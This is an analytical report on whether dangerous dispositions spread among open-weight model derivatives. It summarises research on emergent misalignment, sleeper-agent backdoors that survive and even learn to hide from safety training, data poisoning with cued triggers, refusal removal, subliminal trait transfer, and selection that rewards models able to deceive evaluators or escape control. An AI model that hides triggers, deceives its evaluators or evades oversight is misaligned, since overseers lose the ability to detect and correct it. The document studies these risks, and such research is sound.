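In other ways the trial was easier than a real attack. The organisers supplied a working laboratory and the materials, and let people do the tasks separately. An attacker would have to obtain everything without attracting attention and complete the whole project. The product would also have to be dangerous. To kill on a catastrophic scale, a pathogen would have to spread from person to person, or the attacker would have to expose a very large number of people directly. A model that helps someone grow cells therefore helps with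 only a small part of such an attack.

### Attacks that people have documented

The clearest lead on a real attack comes from Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), which reports that researchers at Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government. The attack may not have involved an open-weight model. An agent is software that gives a model tools and instructions, and open-source agent software can run on a closed model, as ChaosGPT did. Axios gives no sign that the attack came near catastrophic scale.

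Other evidence shows interest in misuse more than actual attacks. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), a security consultant says hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to ignore its safeguards. The same is true of the malicious applications on GitHub and the ISIS supporter who claimed to have researched explosives with an uncensored model. None of these cases involves mass casualties or a biological attack.

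Misuse of closed models is easier to document because the developer can see who is using them and for what, as Hadley (2026) points out in *Guardrails Under Test*. When a criminal runs a model privately, investigators may find the malware without learning which model, if any, wrote it. So although the best-documented AI intrusion of 2026, the one at Hugging Face, involved OpenAI's closed models, it doesn't show that attackers prefer closed models.

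### Why small harms are a poor guide to large ones

The number of small incidents, such as scams and break-ins, is a poor guide to how close a catastrophe is, because small incidents and catastrophes usually involve different people and different obstacles. Most criminals want money, and causing a pandemic would earn them little. A thousand AI-assisted frauds would be good evidence that fraudsters find the models useful, but almost no evidence about whether anyone can make and release a pathogen.

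A large attack also requires success at every stage. Suppose it has five stages, and an attacker has a 20% chance of getting through each one. The chance of completing all five is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If AI made one stage certain to succeed, the chance would still be only 1 in 625. Visible misuse could therefore be common at that stage without much risk of a catastrophe.

But if AI doubled the chance of success at every stage, to 40%, the overall chance would rise 32-fold, to about 1 in 100. The change might go unnoticed, because most attempts would still fail and failed attempts often stay secret. These numbers are invented, and real stages aren't independent, since a competent attacker is likely to do well at several of them. But the example shows why the risk of a large attack can rise quickly while the number of small attacks hardly changes.

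For similar reasons, the absence of a catastrophe so far is only weak reassurance. GLM-5.3 came out in August 2026, so by December the world had about four months of experience with an open model that could build exploits like those in the Firefox study. Even if such models brought an intolerable 10% annual risk of catastrophe, the chance of four months without one would be about 97%. With a 1% annual risk, the chance would be 99.7%, so four months without a catastrophe is very weak evidence for the lower risk over the higher one.

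A longer clean record would be more informative, but only if the models stayed the same. Years without harm from models that couldn't build a browser exploit are little help in judging one that can. Testing the stages where attackers now fail would give better warning, for example by repeating the laboratory trial with current models or running network tests with active defenders.

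## Are dangerous dispositions passed from one model to the next?

The misuse evidence concerns models that do what an attacker asks. A model that acts harmfully without being asked would be a much bigger problem if models built from it inherited the tendency, especially in a family as large as Qwen or Llama. Some dispositions are more likely to be inherited than others.

### Three traits that people run together

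Discussions of "misaligned" open models tend to mix up three things:

- Compliance is a readiness to help with harmful requests. The user supplies the bad intention.
- Ill-will means giving harmful or deceptive answers to people who asked for nothing of the kind. The word describes behaviour and implies nothing about feelings.
- A hidden trigger is a cue, such as a date or a phrase, that switches on harmful behaviour in a model that otherwise behaves well.

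Uncensored models are designed to comply with requests that other models refuse, but removing refusals does not necessarily make a model hostile or give it a trigger for harmful behavior. A model that will explain how to make a bomb may still give honest, considerate answers to people who ask about other things.

*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) shows that removing a model's refusals can have a narrow effect. After researchers removed refusals from a model intended for court work, its compliance with harmful requests on a standard test rose from 14.5% to 55.5%. A publicly available uncensored version of the same base model reached 82.5%. Scores for general knowledge and following instructions moved by at most one point. The score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by 7.1 points, but repeating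 more falsehoods doesn't imply an intent to deceive.

Conversely, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that models with ill-will give harmful answers to harmless questions, while their answers to harmful questions stay largely the same.

Removing refusals can still have side effects. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) had two models and their abliterated versions make 21,600 predictions about whether 60 Warsaw shares would rise or fall over 18 weeks. The abliterated versions predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for one model and 7.4 for the other, and used fewer words expressing uncertainty. None of the models refused the task, so a difference in refusals can't explain these results. The paper is a draft by an independent researcher and didn't test for ill will. But it suggests that an uncensored model acting as an agent may make different decisions from the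 original model, even on tasks that neither would refuse.

### Compression

Most copies of uncensored models are compressed. A perfect compressed copy would have all the original's traits, including any trigger, but real compression is less exact. In a pilot study, Fafuła compared two models that different programs had compressed to four bits per weight, and the main finding turned out to be an artefact of that difference in compression. Repeated runs on the same evidence disagreed in 45% of cases, compared with 5 to 9% in the later study of uncompressed models. The pilot also used more complicated prompts, so compression was not the only cause.

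Refusals may be especially easy to damage. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) cites earlier research in which safety training proved brittle when researchers pruned a model by deleting some of its weights. This is a reason to expect some compressed copies to refuse less often than their parents, but not to expect ill will in a copy whose parent had none. Fafuła's comparison doesn't show whether triggers survive compression, but assuming they don't would be optimistic.

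### Fine-tuning and emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can create harmful dispositions that nobody intended. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming tasks in which the assistant's answers contained security flaws that users had not asked for and the assistant did not mention. The resulting model also misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming, praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

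Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets, which *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other had the same flawed code, but the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither produced broad misbehaviour on the original tests. Flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause it, and Betley and colleagues suspected that it mattered whether the training examples implied a malicious assistant.

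The size of the effect depends on which questions the model is asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had picked because the results were interesting, but 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models, using 240 unfinished sentences. They compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code, to separate emergent misalignment from the degradation that fine-tuning ordinarily causes. For example, when given "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", the copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code ended the sentence with "end the friendship", while the one trained on insecure code described hunting the person down with a gun.

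The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models showed it in both training runs: DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters. Three others showed it in one run, and seven never did. The typical uncensored model is far smaller and may be less susceptible, but that gives little reassurance about the most capable uncensored models.

The low rates may also be due more to the use of insecure code than to the models being open. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues in which Qwen3-32B showed no emergent misalignment after training on insecure code but a rate of about 42% after training on medical data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. *Emergent Misalignment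 Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), however, describes a study of open-weight models that found rates well under 1%. Emergent misalignment is real, but nobody can yet reliably predict which combination of model and data will produce it.

A model may partly inherit its susceptibility to misalignment from its base model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before narrow training could help predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. If that holds up, two models derived from the same base could develop similar faults even if neither got them from the other.

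Stopping training earlier can avoid the problem while losing little of what the model was being trained to do. The models that became misaligned in Schreiber and Goldstein's runs had learned, on average, 93% of the insecure-coding task before the misalignment appeared. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of it by step 8 of 40. A careful developer can test versions saved during training and keep the last one that shows no misalignment, but a hobbyist may publish the final version without testing it.

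### Triggers that survive a clean-up

Further training on good examples also seems to work well. In *An Emergent Mirage*, a misaligned Qwen2.5-14B returned to normal within about 40 good examples and stayed aligned through another attempt to misalign it.

Dubiński and colleagues found a serious problem with such recoveries. They trained models on a mix of harmful and harmless examples, or on harmful examples followed by harmless ones. The resulting models passed the usual tests but misbehaved when a question contained a reminder of the harmful examples.

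In one experiment, the training set consisted of recipes, and only the fish recipes contained poison. GPT-4o trained on this set gave harmless answers to ordinary questions, but when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. In the insecure-code experiments, the cue for misaligned answers was an instruction to format the answer as Python text.

| How the researchers trained GPT-4o | Misaligned answers without the cue | Misaligned answers with the cue |
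|---|---|---|
| 20% poisoned fish recipes, question about making money quickly | 0% | 4.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Near 0% | 0.41% |

Mixing even a small share of harmless chats into the bad data therefore hid the harmful behaviour without removing it. Training on harmless chats afterwards worked much better, leaving a rate of 0.41% with the cue, though that is still about ten times the rate without it. The researchers replicated both results on DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model.

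This matters for derivatives because their makers often combine data from several sources. A little bad data in a large mixture could leave a model with a trigger that ordinary test questions don't reveal. Because the trigger would be accidental, nobody would know to look for it.

People can also plant triggers deliberately. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models that behaved normally until a particular cue appeared. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the hidden behaviour survived attempts to remove it through fine-tuning on good examples and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings shape the model. It also survived adversarial training, in which researchers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train against them. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers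 more precisely, so they hid the behaviour better.

Hubinger and colleagues built their sleeper agents on purpose, so the result doesn't show that triggers are common. They also didn't follow a trigger through several generations of derivatives. But if a trigger can survive training aimed at removing bad behaviour, it could plausibly survive a hobbyist's fine-tune on legal documents. Han and Takahashi mention two methods that fix triggered failures after deployment, but someone has to notice the failure first.

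### Merging

A merged model can inherit traits from several parents. *AlignMerge* (2025) summarises work by Hammoud and colleagues in which a single misaligned parent could dominate the merged model's safety behaviour. The merged model became easier to talk into harmful answers and produced more toxic text. Its scores on ordinary tasks hardly changed, so a maker who checked only those scores would miss the problem.

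Merging can also produce faults that none of the parent models had. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns of this and notes that nobody can test a merged model on every possible input. Simple arithmetic can undo safety training by subtracting the weight changes it made. Restoring selected layers from a safe model can make a merged model safer.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) is more reassuring. It merged tuned versions of Gemma and Qwen with their base models in varying proportions. Scores for avoiding toxic text fell to roughly the base models' level, but scores for hazardous knowledge stayed nearly flat. The paper argues that such merges add no new risk because anyone can already download the base models. This seems fair when a model is merged with its own base, but it doesn't cover merges of two fine-tuned models from unrelated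 developers, each of which may have learned something that the base model lacks.

All this evidence is about compliance, toxicity and knowledge. It provides little information about ill-will towards users who ask harmless questions, and none about whether a trigger in one parent model still works after a merge.

### Distillation and subliminal learning

Distillation can pass on a trait that is visible in the teacher model's outputs. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a trait could also pass through outputs that seemed unrelated to it, an effect they called subliminal learning.

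In a typical experiment, researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard answers that contain anything except numbers and separators. A student model trains on the remaining lists without seeing the instruction about cats. When the researchers ask for its favourite animal, it names cats more often than it did before training. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B. They showed that misalignment could be passed on in this way too.

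The effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) describes Cloud and colleagues' explanation, which is based on the direction in which training moves the weights. Let g be the gradient for imitating the teacher's numbers and h the gradient for acquiring the teacher's trait. One small training step of size η against g changes the loss for the trait by about −η(g · h). If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, g · h is positive, the loss falls, and the student picks up some of the trait even though it is trained only to copy numbers. Starting from the same weights makes this alignment likely. However, the theory covers only a single step and does not guarantee that the gradients stay aligned over a long training run.

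Later experiments in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) support a fairly simple mechanism. The researchers identified a single direction in the teacher's internal activity that corresponded to the trait. Deleting it while the teacher was generating data removed nearly all of the effect on the student, and adding it to a model with no special instruction caused that model's data to pass on the trait.

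The effect is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained student models on 10,000 lists each and varied the size of the adapter. They found weak transfer with very small or very large adapters and none when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. One Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt it had seen in training, but only 12.9% with no system prompt. Preferences for some animals never transferred, and Llama 3.1 showed no effect.

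This is more reassuring for a company that fully retrains its models than for derivatives, because many makers of derivatives use LoRA adapters and people often leave a model's default system prompt in place. Two fine-tunes of Qwen also meet the condition of a shared starting point. So subliminal learning is most plausible among models derived from the same base, when one hobbyist's model generates training data for another's.

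A student model may also inherit a trait inexactly. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favourite colours and found that the student's new favourite was sometimes a colour related to the teacher's. A test for the teacher's exact trait could therefore miss what the student had learned. The teacher and student may not always need to share a base model, either. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites recent work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits passed between different models when the questions covered a broad range of subjects.

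The distillation method probably matters too. Ordinary fine-tuning uses only the words the teacher produced. Some methods also use the probabilities the teacher gave to every alternative, which *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes as a richer channel for subliminal transfer. Anyone can read those probabilities from an open-weight teacher.

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reviews the defences researchers are developing. Some can identify the examples in a dataset that carry a hidden trait. Another method compares models trained on several datasets and suppresses traits that come from a minority of those datasets. This method stops the trait from showing but doesn't stop any single model from learning it, and it doesn't work with only one dataset.

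### Family resemblance in 1.86 million models

All these experiments use models that researchers made for the purpose. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, instead collected information on 1.86 million existing models from Hugging Face and reconstructed their family trees. They borrowed from evolutionary biology and treated each model's metadata, such as its licence, languages and task, as a kind of DNA. They measured how similar two models were by comparing the terms in their metadata, and found the same overall pattern in the model cards, the pages that describe each model.

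Related models resembled each other much more than random pairs did, and siblings (two fine-tunes of one parent) were more alike than parent and child. If the changes were random copying errors, siblings would differ more from each other than from their parent, because each would collect its own errors. Siblings were probably more alike because makers change the same things in the same way. For example, if a base model lists ten languages and two makers each publish an English-only version, the two versions match each other but differ from the parent.

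The changes ran in consistent directions:

- About 15% of the links between parent and child involved a change of licence, usually from a restrictive licence to a permissive one, sometimes against the original terms.
- Lists of supported languages shrank towards English alone.
- A child's model card was about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives had cards with signs of automatic generation.

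Laufer and colleagues measured metadata and model cards but did not test how any of the models behaved, so the similarity they found among related models is not evidence that ill will or triggers pass from one model to the next. Some of the similarity may come from software that fills in the same fields for everyone. They also missed any relationship that the models' makers had not recorded.

The shrinking model cards do matter for dispositions, though, because a trigger like the one Dubiński and colleagues created is much easier to find for someone who knows what was in the training data. If model cards shrink with each generation, the maker of a much later model may not know that one of its ancestors was trained on insecure code.

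### Does repeated modification drift towards misalignment?

One argument for pessimism is that models can become less safe without anyone intending it. Developers add safety training late, as a fairly thin layer on top of everything else a model has learned. Each later developer changes the model for some other purpose and probably doesn't retest its safety. A random change is more likely to damage a carefully trained behaviour than to improve it, and these developers have little reason to repair the damage. After enough generations, the resulting model should be much less safe than the original.

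There is evidence for the individual steps. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a finding by Rim and colleagues that harmless fine-tuning raised harmful response rates by about 6.5% in one class of model. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), GPT-4o-mini produced a death threat about voting after it was fine-tuned on Dolly, a general dataset, but not before. The fine-tuned model still refused most harmful requests, so a test that counted only refusals would have understated the change.

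Han and Takahashi come closest to testing this on real derivatives. They took 14 public models from two small lineages, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, and compared the derivatives with the official safety-trained versions on 15 benchmarks. The eight Llama derivatives were on average 4.9 points worse at declining harmful requests. One of the eight was the raw base model, which never received the official version's training, and without it the average is about 3.1 points. The four Qwen derivatives were on average 0.7 points better.

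Results varied widely around the averages, with no steady decline across these lineages. One Llama derivative was 14.2 points worse than the official model, and another was 6.2 points better. An abliterated Llama was only 1.9 points worse.

Ability declined more consistently than safety. General knowledge and reasoning fell by 9.5 points in the Llama lineage and 9.2 in the Qwen lineage. If careless modification damages both ability and safety, many such changes in succession might produce a model that is badly behaved but not very capable, which would limit the harm it could do.

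Many lineages may also be too short for much drift. Laufer and colleagues found a few that were nearly 40 generations deep, but many family trees are broad and shallow, with most makers starting from a popular base model. When a better one comes out, they can switch to it and leave behind any faults the old lineage has accumulated.

Later changes to a model can also reverse the damage. Han and Takahashi extracted a safety adjustment from each official model and applied it to the derivatives without retraining them. In the Llama lineage, this improved average safety by 8.5 points, more than the derivatives had lost. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports that a related method partly reversed ill will in the misaligned Llama-3.3-70B, cutting its rate from 40.7% to between 21% and 24%.

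Anyone who wants to repair a model can therefore do so easily. But makers beyond the reach of public pressure have little reason to, and makers of uncensored models want the opposite. Dilution can also hide a trait that a full repair would remove. The drift argument is fairly convincing for refusals, which many kinds of change can weaken. It is much less convincing for ill-will, which seems to need particular training data and which ordinary training can suppress by accident. The argument concerns only whether random changes produce dangerous traits, not whether people prefer and copy models that have them.

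### How heritable is each trait?

Compliance is the disposition most clearly passed from one model to the next. A copy of an uncensored model will normally be uncensored too, because refusals return only if someone trains or patches them back in. But inheritance hardly matters here, since anyone who wants a compliant model can easily make one from an unaltered model.

Ill-will seems much less likely to pass from one model to the next. It can arise by accident and pass through distillation in the laboratory, but both depend on details such as model size, the data and the adapter. A few dozen good examples may suppress it. A base model with strong ill-will would still be a serious problem, because its compressed copies would probably keep the ill-will and some fine-tunes might too.

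Hidden triggers may be the most durable of the three. They can survive training meant to remove them, and a maker who doesn't know a trigger exists has no reason to try to remove it. The evidence comes from a few experiments, mostly with triggers that researchers planted or training sets they designed, and there is no good estimate of how many public models have hidden triggers.

No one has yet run a full set of behavioural tests along real lineages. Researchers would give a popular base model and its children and grandchildren, including compressed and merged ones, the same questions under the same conditions. They would measure compliance with harmful requests and ill-will in answers to harmless ones, then repeat both measurements with possible triggers drawn from what is known of each model's training data. If children resembled their own parent more than they resembled similar models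 from other families, that would be evidence of inheritance. Han and Takahashi tested compliance in two small lineages, but they did not test for ill-will or triggers. Until someone runs the full tests on lineages of large, capable models, claims about whether dangerous dispositions are spreading through open models will rest mainly on laboratory experiments.

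## Does weak selection let dangerous traits spread?

A rare trait can spread through a population of models if people keep copying the models that have it. A trait can also become common because nobody removes it. Public pressure helps remove harmful traits from famous models, as it did when OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update. Anonymous derivatives face little of that pressure, so harmful traits might build up among them. Whether they do depends on how often new models acquire each trait and how much it discourages people from copying the models that have it.

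### The conditions for natural selection

Natural selection doesn't require DNA or living things. Maarten Boudry (2025), a philosopher, explains in *The Selfish Machine* that it needs only three conditions, which he takes from the biologist Richard Lewontin:

- Variation: the members of a population differ in their traits.
- Heredity: offspring resemble their parents.
- Differential reproduction: members with some traits leave more offspring than members with others.

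Derivative models vary a great deal. Experiments on fine-tuning and distillation suggest that they strongly inherit compliance, but it is less certain that they inherit ill will and hidden triggers. People also copy some models much more than others. In the 10a Labs survey, people repackaged one account's uncensored models more than four times as often as everyone else's. That alone doesn't show selection, which happens only when people copy some models more because of a trait those models have. People may have chosen this account's models simply because the account is well known.

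Models also change in a way that animals don't, because a maker can add a trait on purpose and every exact copy will have it. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) calls the inheritance of learned improvements Lamarckian evolution, and uses "Darwinian" only for selection among variants that already exist. Derivatives undergo both, so a trait may be common because many people chose to add it, even if nobody copies the models that have it more than other models.

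### What reproduction means for a model

People reproduce a derivative in several ways. Downloading it makes another copy, but most of these copies probably never leave the user's computer. Repackaging puts a nearly identical copy on another page, where more people can find it. Fine-tuning produces a new model with many of the original's traits, and merging combines several models into a new one.

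A trait can do well in one of these ways and badly in another. A role-play model might have a million downloads and no descendants, so its traits would disappear when its users moved on to something newer. The traits of an obscure model might reach far more people if someone mixed it into a popular merge.

The people who copy these models also look for different things. A user notices how the model talks. Someone who repackages models with a script may check only whether a model is new or popular, and someone who merges models may go by benchmark scores. A harmful trait that none of them would notice has no effect on how often they copy the model.

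### Traits people favour and traits they tolerate

People copy models with a favoured trait more often than models without it. A tolerated trait has little or no effect on which models people copy, so it becomes more common only as new models acquire it.

A trait spreads much faster when people prefer to copy the models that have it than when it only arises by accident. Suppose 1% of models have a trait and people copy them twice as often as other models. The ratio of carriers to other models then doubles each generation (one round of copying from parent to child), and carriers become the majority after seven generations. If people instead copy all models equally often, and 1% of new copies acquire the trait by accident, carriers take nearly 70 generations to become the majority.

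A tolerated trait can still spread quickly if it comes with a favoured one. If the best small coding model had a hidden trigger, people would copy the trigger along with the coding ability. Biologists call this hitchhiking. A model's popularity is therefore a poor sign of its safety, since people may have copied it thousands of times for reasons unrelated to its faults.

### The balance between new cases and rejection

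A trait that people dislike can persist if new models keep acquiring it. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) reviews the standard biological model of this process, in which each type of organism multiplies at its own rate and some offspring mutate into other types. Here we need only two types, carriers (models with the trait) and clean models (models without it).

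Let p be the share of models that carry the dangerous trait. For every copy that people make of a clean model, they make 1 − s copies of a carrier, so s measures how strongly they reject the trait. A share m of the clean models' copies acquires the trait, and the carriers' copies always keep it.

The average number of copies per model is (1 − p) + p(1 − s), which simplifies to 1 − sp. Of these, (1 − p)(1 − m) are clean. If p′ is the carriers' share in the next generation, then:

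1 − p′ = (1 − p)(1 − m) / (1 − sp)

The share stops changing when p′ = p. Unless every model is already a carrier, this requires 1 − m = 1 − sp, which gives:

p = m / s

The carriers' share rises when it is below this level, because new cases outweigh rejection, and falls when it is above. If m is at least as large as s, the formula gives 100% or more, so the share rises until the whole population has the trait.

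Suppose 1% of new copies acquire the trait (m = 1%). If people copy carriers half as often as clean models (s = 50%), the trait settles at 2% of the population. If they copy carriers only 2% less often, it settles at 50%, and if they copy them 0.5% less often, it spreads to the whole population. Weak selection can therefore let an unpopular trait become very common. No one has measured m or s for AI models, so these values are only illustrative.

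The balance also takes many generations to reach. This table shows the share of carriers over time, starting from none, if 1% of new copies acquire the trait:

| Generations | Carriers copied half as often | Carriers copied 2% less often | Carriers copied equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7% | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 8.8% | 9.6% |
| 40 | 2.0% | 25.0% | 33.1% |
| In the long run | 2% | 50% | 100% |

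Laufer and colleagues found that many model family trees on Hugging Face are broad and shallow, and that even the deepest have only about 40 generations. After three generations, how much people dislike a trait has made little difference to its spread. Makers also abandon old base models for better ones, which restarts the count of generations unless the new base has the trait too. Slow accumulation over many generations is therefore less worrying than the long-run figures suggest.

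The formula assumes that models never lose the trait, a simplification that matters a good deal for derivatives. Suppose people don't reject carriers at all, but a share m of clean models' copies gain the trait and a share b of carriers' copies lose it. The share of models with the trait then settles at m / (m + b), where gains equal losses. If m is 1% and b is 9%, it settles at 10%, even though nobody is selecting against the trait.

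Most new derivatives come from the Qwen family, so a lasting fault in one popular release could become common within months, even if accidental cases were rare. The other simplification misses this risk because it treats the population as so large that no single model matters much.

### Compliance, ill-will and hidden triggers

Some users favour compliance and look for uncensored models by name, but the uncensored models that 10a Labs found make up well under 1% of the models on Hugging Face. Most people choose a model for other reasons, and a company building a customer-service chatbot may prefer one that refuses. Compliance therefore seems to be favoured by one group of users, with little sign of it spreading more widely. Selection also adds little danger because compliant models are so easy to make.

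Few people want a model that deceives them or gives them harmful advice. If a coding assistant urged its users to attack their friends, most would switch, and anyone thinking of building on it would choose another model. People would probably strongly reject visible ill will even without press coverage, and it also seems fairly easy to train away.

But users don't reject every harmful trait. OpenAI suspects that users' ratings helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, and a hobbyist who tunes a derivative on similar ratings could get the same result. The derivative could then spread because people like its flattery, and no company could withdraw it.

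Selection by users does little to remove hidden triggers, because people can reject only what they notice. Suppose half of the people who saw a trigger's effects would stop copying the model, but only 4% of users ever saw them. The overall rejection rate would be 2%, compared with 50% if everyone saw the effects. If 1% of new copies acquired the trigger, its share of the population would settle at 50%, compared with 2% if everyone saw the effects.

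The same arithmetic gives a much smaller share of models with triggers if copies rarely acquire them. Accidental triggers seem to need unusual training data, so m could be far below 1%. If one copy in 10,000 acquired a trigger and s was still 2%, only 0.5% of models would have one in the long run. But triggers can survive training meant to remove bad behaviour, so few copies may lose them. Someone can also deliberately plant a trigger in a model that is otherwise very good and let other people spread it.

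### Selecting models with imperfect tests

Stronger selection doesn't help if people select for the wrong thing. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated what happens when people choose models by their scores on alignment tests, which are meant to measure good behaviour. Each simulated model has a set of "beliefs", and each belief has one score for how good it looks on the test and another for how good it really is for the world. A deceptive belief looks good but does harm. Models with higher test scores are more likely to become parents of the next generation, so real harm affects reproduction only as far as the test detects it.

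The result depended mainly on ρ, the correlation between a belief's test score and its real value. Before any selection, the expected share of deceptive beliefs is 1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π, which is 25% when ρ is 0 and about 10% when ρ is 0.8. In the simplest simulations, the final share averaged 35% when ρ was 0 and 0% when ρ was 1. Stronger selection made the populations settle sooner but had little effect on the final share.

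Eicher then drew the starting beliefs from separate benign, neutral and deceptive groups. When 10% came from the deceptive group, 32% of the final beliefs were deceptive. Selection may not explain the whole increase, because the final count includes any beliefs from the neutral or benign groups that happened to be harmful and score well.

In another version, random mutations gave each generation new beliefs. Stronger selection then raised test scores substantially but slightly lowered real value. When Eicher also made similar beliefs respond to the same questions, beliefs that scored badly could spread alongside ones that scored well, much like genetic hitchhiking.

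Better detection of harmful beliefs alone reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but test scores fell too. Changing the questions to target common deceptive beliefs, also tried alone, lowered real value. Combining both with mutation reduced the deceptive share by 8.7 points without a significant loss in test scores. Eicher didn't test the remedies in pairs, so it isn't clear whether all three were necessary.

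The beliefs are simulated, with fixed values and identical evaluators, so the percentages don't measure how common deception is in real models. The result about test quality is more useful. Derivatives have no central evaluator who could keep improving the test. Their makers often choose a parent model by its popularity or its score on a fixed benchmark, neither of which would reveal a trigger.

Harris considers a future in which AI systems design their own successors and humans decide how much computing power each one gets. Because an AI system can design a successor very unlike itself, he models the possible programs as an endlessly branching tree on which no program appears twice, rather than using the small, reversible mutations of biology. He then proves how populations on that tree behave.

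Fitness, meaning reproductive success, does not necessarily rise over time. A program's long-run success depends on how all its descendants do, so a popular program's lineage can still die out. Harris shows that fitness approaches its highest reachable level if it has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of founding a line of descendants just like itself.

Reaching that level isn't necessarily good for people. If real ability and deceiving human evaluators both increase fitness, selection produces AI systems that are both capable and deceptive. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective performance at a well-defined task, so that there is no human judge to deceive.

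Today's derivatives don't design their successors, so these proofs don't apply to them directly. The point about human judgment still seems relevant wherever makers choose models by user ratings. An objective test, such as whether a program runs correctly, would reward flattery less. But it would not reveal a trigger it didn't activate, so at best it would stop favouring deception without selecting against it.

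Harris also describes a biological effect called "survival of the flattest", in which a very fit type can lose to a less fit one if its offspring easily shed the traits that made it fit. Safety training may have this weakness. Suppose people slightly prefer models with reliable refusals, but fine-tuning often damages those refusals. If the damage happens too often for this preference to offset, m exceeds s and the models with reliable refusals eventually disappear.

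### Breeding or an ecosystem?

Researchers also disagree about whether AI evolution is more like breeding dogs or more like evolution in the wild. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, made the pessimistic case in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argued that AI systems already meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, since they vary, form lines of descent and compete in a market that keeps the most successful. He expected companies and governments to hand more decisions to the most effective AI agents to beat their rivals. He wrote that these agents would "tend to be deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints".

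Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich accept that AI systems meet the conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs also evolved through variation, heredity and differential reproduction, and most of them are friendly because breeders selected against aggression. Boudry counts an animal as domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and by this standard AI systems are domesticated. Only blind selection, in which nobody chooses the winners, tends to produce selfishness. Boudry and Friederich also accept that superintelligent AI systems could be gravely dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

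They don't think competition between companies changes this, because customers want safe products. Boudry's example is the airline Pan Am. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed serious security failures at the airline, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to its bankruptcy.

This part of the argument is much weaker for derivatives. Pan Am had a name, paying customers and money to lose, but the pseudonymous maker of a free model may have none of these. The only market pressure left is that users can choose another model, and they can do that only in response to faults they can see.

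In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels joined the dispute with a paper in the journal *PNAS*. They distinguish "breeder" settings, in which humans set the goals and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" ones, in which selection arises without human control. One of their examples of an ecosystem is Tierra, an experiment in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites and deception emerged without anyone selecting for them.

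The three researchers think the comparison with domestic animals is too reassuring. According to HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they argue that breeders chose animals for traits that left humans in control, while developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could erode control. They also warn that imperfect attempts to stop AI from reproducing would favour the systems best at escaping, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

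Hosting rules could have a similar effect. If Hugging Face deleted every model with "uncensored" in its name, only models with less obvious names would remain. Makers would probably rename their models on purpose, so this wouldn't be blind evolution, but researchers and hosts would still have more trouble identifying the models that remained.

Open weights are central to the disagreement. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry note that open-weight models are cheap to copy and modify, and that many users, hobbyists and competitors influence which ones succeed. They write that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Even if the original developer selects for obedience, later users may select for engagement or the ability to evade filters.

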